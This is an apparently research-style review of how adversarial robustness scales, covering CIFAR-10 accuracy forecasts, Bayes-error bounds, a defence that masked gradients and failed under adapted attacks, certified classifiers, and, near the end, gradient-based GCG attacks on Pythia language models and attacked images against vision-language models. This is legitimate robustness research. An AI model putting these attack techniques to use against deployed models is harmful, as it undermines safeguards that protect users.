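The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can have when some inputs could belong to more than one class. Zhang and Sun give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. They estimated how the images of each class are distributed, spread each distribution over the changes an attacker can make, and calculated how much the classes then overlapped. This gave an unavoidable error of about 32.5 per cent, which limits accuracy to about 67.5 per cent. They note that the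 best certified accuracy had risen only from 53.89 per cent in 2017 to 62.84 per cent in 2023, which is consistent with that limit.

However, their calculation used a limit of 2/255, and Bartoldson and colleagues' best model scored 73.71 per cent at 8/255. A model that resists every change of up to 8/255 also resists every change of up to 2/255, so its robust accuracy at the smaller limit must be at least as high. Zhang and Sun say that their bound doesn't depend on the classifier or on how it was trained. For the bound to be right, AutoAttack must have missed successful attacks on more than 600 images, even though it could make changes four times as large. It is much more likely that the bound is too low.

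One likely cause is how Zhang and Sun estimated the distributions. They used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each known image and adds the bumps together. With 3,072 values per image, the known images are far too sparse for this to work reliably, and wide bumps can make classes overlap even when their images are far apart.

The formula also seems to count the attacker's changes twice. In a one-dimensional example, every cat has the value 0, every dog has the value 20, and the attacker can move a value by up to 8. Attacked cats then lie between −8 and 8 and attacked dogs between 12 and 28, so a threshold at 10 always separates them. The formula first spreads the cats and dogs over these ranges, then also rejects any point in one range that lies within 8 of the other. This rejects cats between 4 and 8 and dogs between 12 and 16, a quarter of each class, so the formula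 gives an unavoidable error of 25 per cent when the true figure is zero.

Zhang and Sun reply to the argument from class separation that more than a third of the images in CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for CIFAR-10 images, do not have a single agreed label. This is good evidence of real uncertainty, even without an attack. But their strictest theorem counts an image as a certain failure if its label is at all uncertain. Applied to CIFAR-10H, the theorem would limit accuracy to two thirds even if the attacker changed nothing, yet the best models get almost every unmodified image right. The benchmark has one fixed label for each image, and a model can learn to predict that label even if a few people would choose another.

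The maximum accuracy also depends on how strict the robustness requirement is. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers a weaker standard that tolerates wrong answers on a small share of the allowed changes to an image. The lowest possible error under this standard is comparable to that under the strict standard when the allowed changes are much smaller.

### What "perfect robustness is impossible" can mean

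Bartoldson and colleagues' claim in their abstract that "perfect robustness is impossible" is, taken literally, almost certainly false for the fixed CIFAR-10 test set. A program could store all 10,000 test images with their labels, find a stored image within 8 steps of any attacked one, and return its label. This works as long as no two test images with different labels are within 16 steps of each other. Yang and colleagues don't list distances between test images, but such a pair is very unlikely because the closest two training images with different labels, out of 50,000 images, are 54 steps apart.

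The program would label even the deceptive images correctly, because an image of a horse that looks like a dog after an attack is still within 8 steps of the stored photograph of the horse. People and models trained in the normal way can't use this information because they have never seen the original, so the program's perfect score doesn't show that such a model could do the same.

The claim is more plausible for models that have to learn from other images. If an attacked horse looks just like a typical dog, the training data may give a model no basis for choosing "horse". Training can make this worse, because its attacks can also produce invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks like a dog, or like something between the two, after the ten-step attack they use in training. The model then learns to label this image "horse", which could make it worse at recognising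 dogs. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images from training as well. However, nobody has proved a limit for learned models, and the human study can't show where one would be.

A model that classifies images the way people do would agree with most of the raters on the roughly 280 deceptive images, and the benchmark would count those answers as wrong. This alone would lower its accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. To get a perfect score, it would have to disagree with most people on these images, for example by labeling a picture "horse" when they see a dog.

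## How models trained since 2024 compare with the forecast

The main new evidence since the 2024 study is a vision transformer that scored 74.97 per cent under AutoAttack, using about 1.5 times the compute of that study's best model. Approach 2 predicts about 72.8 per cent for a WideResNet with the same compute. WideResNets tend to score about a point above the prediction, so the new architecture seems to add roughly one more point. This fits the forecast of slow gains fairly well, but no model has come close enough to a ceiling to test it.

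### The leaderboard in 2026

In a copy of the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 from 2 April 2026, the best model by Bartoldson and colleagues still ranks first, with 73.71 per cent robust accuracy. No entry is dated later than 2024. This could look like a sign that robustness has reached a limit.

The table for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, makes that reading less likely. In a copy of RobustBench's table from 3 April 2026, a 2023 model by Wang and colleagues is still in first place, with 42.66 per cent, and again no models from 2025 or 2026 are listed. The vision transformers have higher reported scores on both datasets but appear in neither table, so the leaderboard is an incomplete record of recent progress.

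### A gain that disappeared under a stronger attack

The second entry in the CIFAR-10 table shows why a new AutoAttack score isn't enough to test the forecast. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took the 73.71 per cent model and changed it without any retraining. They placed an extra operation before each activation function. For a value $a$ in a channel with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the operation is

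$$a \;\to\; \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Small variations around the mean disappear, and larger ones pass through unchanged. The idea is that attackers can exploit the small variations, which carry little information about the class. The threshold $\alpha$ (unrelated to the scaling exponent) is typically about 0.25. AutoAttack accuracy rose to 75.28 per cent, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

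However, the operation is flat near the mean, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues added it after training because zero gradients would have interfered with learning. Zero gradients also interfere with attacks that follow the gradient. They acknowledge this, but report that the method also helped against attacks that don't use gradients, and that attacks adapted to it reduced accuracy only slightly.

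The RobustBench evaluations contradict the last claim. They use an attack that runs the network as it is but replaces the flat operation with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients:

| Model and dataset | Original model (per cent) | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 (a modified WideResNet), CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
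| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In all three cases, the modified model does worse than the original. The first model's apparent gain of 1.57 points would require about four times the compute on the fitted curve. Someone who used the AutoAttack score to check the forecast would wrongly conclude that the field had moved well ahead of it. Croce and colleagues invite adapted attacks to keep new defences from becoming too closely fitted to AutoAttack.

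### Vision transformers with the same synthetic images

The more informative results come from 2025. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers of two sizes, ViT-B/2 (85 million parameters) and ViT-L/2 (302 million), on the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released. Both models divide each image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels.

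Wu and colleagues followed Wang and colleagues' training recipe, with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, but changed the optimiser and the TRADES weight. They used the Lion optimiser because ViT-B/2 trained badly with the usual one, reaching only 75.06 per cent clean accuracy. Lion does not explain the transformers' advantage over WideResNets, since it raised the score of a WideResNet-28-10 only from 67.31 to 67.42 per cent. Lowering the TRADES weight from 5 to 3 raised the accuracy of ViT-B/2 from 70.98 to 71.31 per cent. It also changed the loss, which is no longer the quantity that the scaling laws predict, so only accuracies can be compared.

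The transformers' compute has to be estimated:

1. Wu and colleagues give 21.85 billion operations for one forward pass of ViT-B/2 and 38.81 billion for WideResNet-70-16. The second figure is half the usual count, so ViT-B/2 needs 43.7 billion by the usual count.
2. The 21.85 billion is almost exactly 85 million parameters times 257, the number of patches plus one extra position for the class. The same rule gives ViT-L/2 about 155 billion operations by the usual count.
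3. The longest run had 10,000 epochs of 50,000 images, or 500 million images. At 27 forward passes per image, this comes to about $2.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs.

The reported training speeds roughly support the second step. ViT-B/2 trained 3.3 times as fast as ViT-L/2, and the estimate implies 3.6 times. ViT-L/2 took about 1.5 times as much training compute as WideResNet-94-16, although it beat the earlier record with fewer parameters than that model's 366 million, as Wu and colleagues stress. It took more compute because a transformer of this kind uses about 514 operations per parameter in a forward pass, compared with 291 for a WideResNet.

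The next table compares the scores with Approach 2's predictions for a WideResNet with the best split of the same compute. The predictions use an FID of 1.65 for the two models from Bartoldson and colleagues and 1.82 for the others. Each is the formula's output minus one point, to convert from PGD to AutoAttack.

| Model | Training FLOPs | Predicted (per cent) | Measured (per cent) | Difference (points) |
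|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 69.9 | 70.69 | 0.8 |
| WideResNet-82-8, Bartoldson and colleagues | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 70.2 | 71.59 | 1.4 |
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 72.7 | 73.71 | 1.0 |
| ViT-B/2, 2,000 epochs | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 69.0 | 71.31 | 2.3 |
| ViT-B/2, 6,000 epochs | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 70.6 | 72.52 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/2, 2,000 epochs | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 70.8 | 72.17 | 1.4 |
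| ViT-L/2, 10,000 epochs | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 72.8 | 74.97 | 2.2 |

On average, the WideResNets score about 1.1 points above their predictions and the transformers about 2.0 points above theirs, so the new architecture and its recipe seem to add about one point. A WideResNet that scored 1.1 points above its prediction would need about three times as much compute as the best transformer to match its score.

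Wu and colleagues reported these scores themselves, and one of their tables gives 74.94 instead of 74.97 per cent. AutoAttack is probably reasonably reliable for the transformers, because they contain nothing like the MeanSparse operation, but RobustBench has not evaluated them. Huang and colleagues provide some support, having reached 72.03 per cent with ViT-B/2 and the same number of synthetic images by adding their extra loss term.

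### Eight views of each image

The fit assumes that nearly every training image is new. The longest transformer run used 500 million images, counting repeats. Of these, 80 per cent came from a set of 50 million synthetic images, so the run used each synthetic image about eight times and each real photograph about 2,000 times. WideResNet-94-16 had 300 million different synthetic images for the same length of training.

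Training on repeated images clearly improves robustness. Training ViT-B/2 for three times as long raised its robust accuracy by 1.2 points, while the WideResNet formula predicts 1.8 points for three times as many new images. Training ViT-L/2 for five times as long added 2.8 points, slightly more than the 2.5 predicted for five times as many new images. Counting only the 50 million distinct images would therefore greatly exaggerate the transformer's advantage, because the fit would then predict only about 68 per cent under AutoAttack for a WideResNet with 302 million parameters.

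ViT-L/2 seems to benefit more from long training than ViT-B/2 does. At 2,000 epochs, ViT-L/2 was only 0.9 points better, although the formula predicts a gain of 1.6 points from the added parameters. Approach 2 can't represent this pattern, which also appeared in the small WideResNets excluded from its fit. But each setting appears to have been run only once, so some of the difference could be due to noise or the recipe.

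Wu and colleagues expect that the better images from the 2024 study would make their model even more robust. According to Approach 2, lowering the FID from 1.82 to 1.65 would add only about 0.3 points at this scale. A larger number of distinct images might matter more, but nobody has measured this for transformers.

Transformers depend heavily on synthetic data. After 1,000 epochs of training, ViT-B/2 reached 56.85 per cent robust accuracy under 40-step PGD with real photographs alone, and 73.77 per cent when 90 per cent of the training images were synthetic. The best transformer on the leaderboard, from 2022, has 57.58 per cent under AutoAttack. A comparison made before large synthetic datasets were available would have made transformers look like a poor choice.

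### What a new architecture could change in the formula

A one-point advantage could come from a smaller $A$ or a larger $\alpha$, which would reduce the loss due to limited model size without affecting the ceiling. It could also come from a lower floor $E$, which would raise the ceiling.

The table shows how large each change to the WideResNet law would have to be to add one point at $2.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, and what would happen to that gain with more compute. The figures are for EDM images and the best split at each budget.

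| Change | Advantage at 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs (points) | Advantage at 10²⁵ FLOPs (points) | Effect on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ lower by 20 per cent | 1.0 | 0.4 | none |
| $\alpha$ of 0.252 instead of 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.4 | none |
| Floor lower by 0.013 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 point higher |

Even with nearly 5,000 times the compute, the first two changes would look the same, and the third would differ from them by only 0.6 points. An architecture can also change $B$ or $\beta$, with similar results.

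The four transformer runs can't show which term of the scaling law changed. Their advantage over the prediction is 2.3, 1.9, 1.4 and 2.2 points, in order of increasing compute. If only $A$ or $\alpha$ had changed, the advantage would shrink as compute grows. It doesn't clearly do so, but the runs span less than a 20-fold range of compute, over which the expected shrinkage is only about 0.3 points, smaller than the scatter between runs. Wu and colleagues would need a grid of transformer sizes and dataset sizes, like the one used for WideResNets, to fit the terms separately. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest testing their conclusions on vision transformers.

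### Slow gains, and a ceiling still out of reach

The 2024 forecast has been fairly accurate for short extrapolations. It slightly underestimated the robust accuracy of WideResNets and underestimated that of transformers by more, but these errors of about 1 to 2 points are small compared with the 20-point gap between the best WideResNet's robust accuracy and its clean accuracy of 93.68 per cent.

 

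The transformer runs also confirm that Debenedetti and colleagues' power law is too pessimistic. Its exponent of 0.01 predicts that five times the compute would raise ViT-L/2 from 72.17 to about 73.3 per cent, but the model reached 74.97. The measured scores imply an exponent of 0.024 for ViT-L/2 and 0.015 for ViT-B/2. Gains are still slow. Approach 2 predicts that a WideResNet at the compute budget of the longest transformer run would gain only 2.2 points from ten times the compute.

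The best transformer's score doesn't show which proposed limit is correct, because it is below all of them. For EDM images, it is about 2 points short of the lowest limit, Approach 3's, which is about 77 per cent under AutoAttack. A transformer that clearly passed 77 per cent with these images would show that this limit doesn't apply to transformers, but the limit could still hold for WideResNets, since it may depend on the architecture. A tenfold larger run would probably not decide between Approaches 2 and 3, because they predict similar gains of about 2.2 and 1.8 points.

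### Why so few groups have tried

The small number of record attempts since 2024 seems to reflect a lack of effort more than a limit on accuracy. Wu and colleagues beat the top scores on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards with a standard transformer and, for CIFAR-10, synthetic images that had been public since 2023. Their CIFAR-100 score of 44.07 per cent is 1.4 points above the one that had led since 2023, so accuracy there had not reached its maximum, despite the lack of new entries.

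A large laboratory could supply much more compute than has been used so far. At the reported speed, the longest ViT-L/2 run took about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of Google's AI chips. Ten times as much compute would take very roughly 30,000 hours on H100 GPUs at 40 per cent of their peak rate. That is a lot for a university group. Wu and colleagues warn that even the compute needed for their own runs may keep others from reproducing them. Data was also an obstacle, because the images from the 2024 study were not public when they submitted their paper.

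Much current research is done at a far smaller scale. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its defence on ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10. A competing 2026 method in the paper's comparison scores 48.10 to 60.44 per cent on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. Such experiments can show whether a method helps small networks, but not whether it would raise the record or the forecast limit.

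The forecast may have contributed to the shortage of large runs. If ten times the compute adds about 2 points on a dataset of small images, few groups have a reason to pay for it, even if the true limit is far above current results.

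## Robustness fits for other models, data and attacks

Robustness also grows slowly in most other settings researchers have examined, including certified classifiers, ImageNet models and language models. There is much less evidence about whether it has a ceiling. The only fitted floor comes from a study of text search, and most of the other evidence consists of short series of measurements or formulas that can't level off.

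### Certified accuracy and the number of images

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured how certified accuracy depends on the number of training images. Certified accuracy counts only images that the network provably classifies correctly under every allowed attack. Their networks are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that moving an image by some distance moves the list of class scores by at most the same distance. If an attacker can move the image by at most $\varepsilon$, the right class still has the highest score as long as its original score was more than $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ above every other class's.

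The attack limit here is $\varepsilon = 36/255$ in Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The standard CIFAR-10 rule lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 steps of 1/255. Changing them all by 8 steps gives a length of 443 steps, about 12 times the Euclidean limit. But the Euclidean limit lets an attacker change a single value by 36 steps, which the standard rule forbids. The percentages are therefore not comparable, though the shapes of the curves can be.

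Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, using proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep compute constant. Each doubling of the number of images added about 5 percentage points to accuracy. They ran the same test on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and describe the three datasets together as following an S-shaped curve. Accuracy starts near chance, rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of images, and flattens as it approaches 100 per cent.

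They didn't fit a formula or a floor. The CIFAR-10 results show only the straight part of the curve. It must end somewhere, because one network reached 62 per cent when trained on the full dataset, and at 5 points per doubling it would pass 100 per cent at about 10 million images. The curve flattens on MNIST because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so the flattening isn't evidence of a lower ceiling.

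More training time on the same images helped much less, and its benefit shrank as training got longer. Prach and Lampert also trained on up to 1 million generated images, with 3,000 epochs for every dataset size, so compute grew with the data. Accuracy kept rising beyond 50,000 images, but the gains eventually shrank for the 1-Lipschitz networks. Prach and Lampert suggest this happened because the networks stayed the same size and the generated images were of lower quality than photographs.

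Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, continued to improve with the same generated images. This suggests that the limit comes more from the networks than from the images, although the smoothing results are estimates from 1,000 noisy copies rather than proofs.

Other published results also suggest that generated images help less than photographs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) lists an earlier 83-million-parameter network with 69.8 per cent certified accuracy without generated images and 78.1 per cent with them. According to Prach and Lampert, the second result used 1 million additional images. This made the training set about 21 times as large, so each doubling added roughly 2 points, less than half the rate for photographs. The starting accuracy was higher, though, which may explain part of the difference.

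### How growth can be slow without a ceiling

Prach and Lampert also proved that robustness can require an enormous amount of data even when a perfectly robust classifier exists. In their example, each input is a list of $d$ numbers. The first $d-1$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns each combination a label. The last number is tiny, and its sign indicates the label.

An ordinary classifier can always be right by reading the last number. An attacker can erase this number, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule, which it can do only one combination at a time. There are $2^{d-1}$ combinations, so each extra dimension doubles the data needed. In the two-class problem of Schmidt and colleagues, the data needed grew only with $\sqrt{d}$.

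A classifier that memorises the combinations it has seen and guesses the rest has a robust accuracy of 50 per cent plus half the share of combinations seen. When it has seen 1 per cent of them, its robust accuracy is 50.5 per cent. A researcher could not infer from this early part of the curve that the limit is 100 per cent.

CIFAR-10 has a milder version of the same problem. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 patterns, ordered from those along which the images vary most to those along which they vary least. The last 2,560 patterns together account for only 2 per cent of the variation. An ordinary network trained on these alone classified 85 per cent of test images correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network reached only 9 per cent certified accuracy even on its training images. A robust classifier therefore can't use much of the information that ordinary classifiers learn from.

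The paper gives two informal explanations for the straight-line fit against the logarithm of the number of training images, $n$. In one, only the few training images closest to a test image matter, so the chance that a new image is among them is proportional to $1/n$. Adding up these chances gives $\ln n$, so each doubling of $n$ helps by the same amount.

The second explanation uses the distance from a test image to its nearest training image. On CIFAR-10, this distance shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/28}$. Doubling the data shortens the distance by about 2.4 per cent, and halving the distance would take some 270 million times as many images. A power law with such a small exponent looks almost like a logarithm over any range that researchers can test, so they can't tell from a straight line on their plots which formula is right.

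### Larger certified models

Hu and colleagues varied model size instead of data. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on 400 ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy for changes of Euclidean length up to 1:

| Parameters (approximate) | Wider networks, 32 layers (per cent) | Deeper networks, width 2,048 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9 | 22.4 |
| 128 million | 24.5 | 24.7 |
| 256 million | 26.2 | 26.2 |
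| 512 million | 28.2 | 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 30.0 | 26.8 |

Doubling the parameters by widening the network adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points each time, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers seems to stop helping after 64 layers. However, in another comparison Hu and colleagues report 28.9 per cent for the same 128-layer network, instead of 26.8. If the higher figure is right, going from 64 to 128 layers added 2 points, and the gains from depth had not levelled off either.

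They fitted no formula to these results. Even if width keeps adding about 1.8 points per doubling, a network would need about 2,500 times as many parameters as the largest one in the table to reach 50 per cent. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, going from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 21.1 to 22.4 per cent.

Larger models also need enough data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing the model from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2 to 73.2 per cent, but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, increasing the model from 256 million to 512 million parameters improved accuracy at all three limits they tested.

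### Adversarial training on a billion images

The closest parallel to the CIFAR-10 forecast is adversarial training on ImageNet, which also limits how much the attacker can change each pixel value and tests models with AutoAttack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) scaled models from about 200 million parameters in earlier work to 1 billion, and training data from about 1 million images to more than 1 billion. Its best model reached 71.0 per cent robust accuracy with a limit of 4/255 per pixel value, 11.4 points above the previous record.

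Most of the images came from the web with captions instead of class labels, so a text encoder turned each caption into a training target. Training started with small images and weak attacks to save compute, then switched briefly to larger images and stronger attacks.

In tests on a smaller vision transformer, using images 112 pixels wide instead of 224 in the first of two training stages cut compute to a quarter and lowered accuracy under PGD from 54.5 to 52.5 per cent. Without the short second stage, accuracy was 39.3 per cent. A given amount of compute therefore improves accuracy far more in the second stage than in the first, so a law that assumes fixed compute per image, like the one for CIFAR-10, would have to treat the stages separately.

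The record doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the model, the data and the training schedule all changed. However, two of the released models differ only in size, with the same training data and schedule. The repository from Wang, Li and colleagues lists 69.8 per cent for ViT-H/14, which has about 630 million parameters, and 71.0 per cent for ViT-g/14, which has 1 billion. The 1.2-point difference is consistent with slow growth, but two models aren't enough to determine a floor.

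These results show that models trained on many real images can reach high robust accuracy on a harder classification problem than CIFAR-10. ViT-g/14's accuracy falls by about 13 points under attack, compared with 20 for Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model. But the ImageNet attacks are limited to perturbations half as large, and the images have far more pixels, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that the forecast limit for CIFAR-10 is too low.

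### Perturbations with no size limit

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fitted formulas to 36 existing image models, which had 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested six types of perturbation: random changes in colour or brightness, two kinds of geometric masks laid over the picture, manipulations with added objects, common corruptions, and artistic renderings.

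The measure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the percentage of initially correct answers that become wrong. Fitted separately to the number of training images $D$ and the number of parameters $N$, it is

$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} D, \qquad \text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} N$$

Ten times as many images lower the attack success rate by about 3.2 points, and ten times as many parameters lower it by 13.4. But larger models had usually trained on more images, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two. A joint fit gives

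$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} N$$

so most of the apparent benefit of data disappears once model size is in the formula. The number of images also says nothing about their quality. DINOv2-G, which trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest rate, 10.3 per cent. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images only came close to it.

In the formulas fitted by Zimmerli and colleagues, every tenfold increase in model size or data lowers the attack success rate by a constant amount, so the improvements never saturate, although the paper describes them as saturating logarithmically. The predicted rate eventually falls below zero. The model-size formula reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, only 12 times the size of the largest model tested. The data formula reaches zero at about $4 \times 10^{17}$ images, and it gives an implausibly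 low attack success rate of just 56 per cent for a model trained on a single image.

The true curve must bend before either limit, but the results from these models are not enough to locate the bend. For DINOv2-G, the model-size formula predicts about 20 per cent, nearly twice the measured rate. With errors this large, a formula that levels off at 5 per cent might fit about as well as one that continues to zero.

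These attack success rates can't be compared with results under the 8/255 rule. A mask or a new artistic style changes pixel values by far more than 8 steps, but nobody searches for the version that does the most damage to a particular model, as AutoAttack does. The best CIFAR-10 model from Bartoldson and colleagues has an attack success rate of 21 per cent under AutoAttack, twice DINOv2-G's rate, but this difference doesn't show which model is more robust. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

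Six human participants stayed above 93 per cent accuracy on a ten-class task even with the strongest mask, so invalid images are unlikely to explain much of the models' failure on it.

### Language models and a fixed safety target

The only fit with a floor is for dense retrieval, in which a language model turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and matches them. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports that robustness to unfamiliar data follows a power law in model size plus a constant, which is the floor, and changes more gradually than ordinary performance. The constant is larger for robustness than for ordinary performance, and the paper attributes this to inconsistent labels in the test datasets. If so, better labels could lower the floor without any change to the models.

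Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asked how much compute a defence needs as the model grows. He reanalysed adversarial-training data released with *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* for Pythia, a family of open language models, and registered his analysis plan before looking at the outcomes. The main task was spam detection, with eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose text that makes the classifier fail.

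For each run, Canale recorded the compute spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until the attack success rate fell to 10 per cent and stayed there at the next check. He then fitted

$$\text{defence compute} \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large needs about four times as much defence compute. Pretraining compute grows tenfold over the same step, because all the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text. The defence's share of pretraining compute therefore falls, from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest.

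The exponent may be too low, because smaller models were trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly. For the four smallest models, which had the same number of rounds, the estimated exponent was 0.25, with a wide interval from −0.37 to 0.87. The exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49.

This formula gives the compute needed to reach one level of robustness, and it would look much the same whether the attack success rate could eventually fall only to 8 per cent or all the way to zero. All 16 runs on the main task reached 10 per cent, so the target was above any floor that might exist. Canale also tried targets of 20 and 5 per cent, which gave exponents of 0.47 and 0.58. These exponents describe how the compute needed for each target grows with model size. A test for a floor would instead keep the model fixed, lower the target step by step, and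 check whether the compute needed starts to rise steeply. It would also need more than the 500 test examples used here, because zero successful attacks in 500 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.6 per cent.

The choice of target matters in the CIFAR-10 forecast. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model has 93.68 per cent clean accuracy, so a 10 per cent attack success rate would mean 84.3 per cent robust accuracy. Under Approach 2, that accuracy is reachable with perfect images but is just above the ceiling for the best available images.

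Missing a target doesn't prove that a floor exists either. When the Pythia models were trained against a weaker attack that inserts random text, none of them reached the 10 per cent target under GCG, and their lowest rates were between 15 and 35 per cent. Models of the same sizes reached the target after training against GCG itself, so the apparent limit came from the training method.

### Compute spent after training

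A model can also use more compute each time it answers, for example by reasoning through several steps first. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes vision-language models, which answer questions about images, more robust. Bartoldson, who was first author on the 2024 CIFAR-10 study, led the project.

Earlier work had found that more reasoning greatly reduced the success of many text attacks but did little against attacked images. On a set of 200 such images, OpenAI's o1-v model had an attack success rate of 46 per cent, and still 39 per cent at the highest level of compute shown. McDonald and colleagues proposed that extra compute helps more when a model's training data resembles the attacked data. They compared models on the same images, with and without step-by-step reasoning:

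| Model | Adversarial training | Clean images (per cent) | Attacked images (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 69.5 to 82.0 | 38.0 to 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | image encoder only | 61.5 to 71.0 | 56.0 to 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | extensive | 62.0 to 72.5 | 62.0 to 73.0 |

Reasoning helped the two adversarially trained models on attacked images, but the first model's gain was not significant at the study's 1 per cent threshold. The two adversarially trained models improved by about the same amount on clean images, so reasoning seems to have made them better at classification in general, with adversarial training letting that improvement carry over to attacked images. Greater size did not make up for a lack of such training. With reasoning, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, which has 90 billion parameters, went only from 27.0 to 27.5 per cent on attacked images.

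In a harder test, the attacker knew the model's parameters and could change each pixel value by up to 64/255. McDonald and colleagues added a defensive instruction to the prompt and repeated part of it to use more compute. For Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5, one copy doubled the average number of attack steps needed, from 25.4 to 50.8, while five copies raised it only to 63.2. They fitted no formula, and four levels of compute would be too few to determine a limit. The gain per copy clearly shrinks, though, and requiring more steps only delays the attack rather than stopping it.
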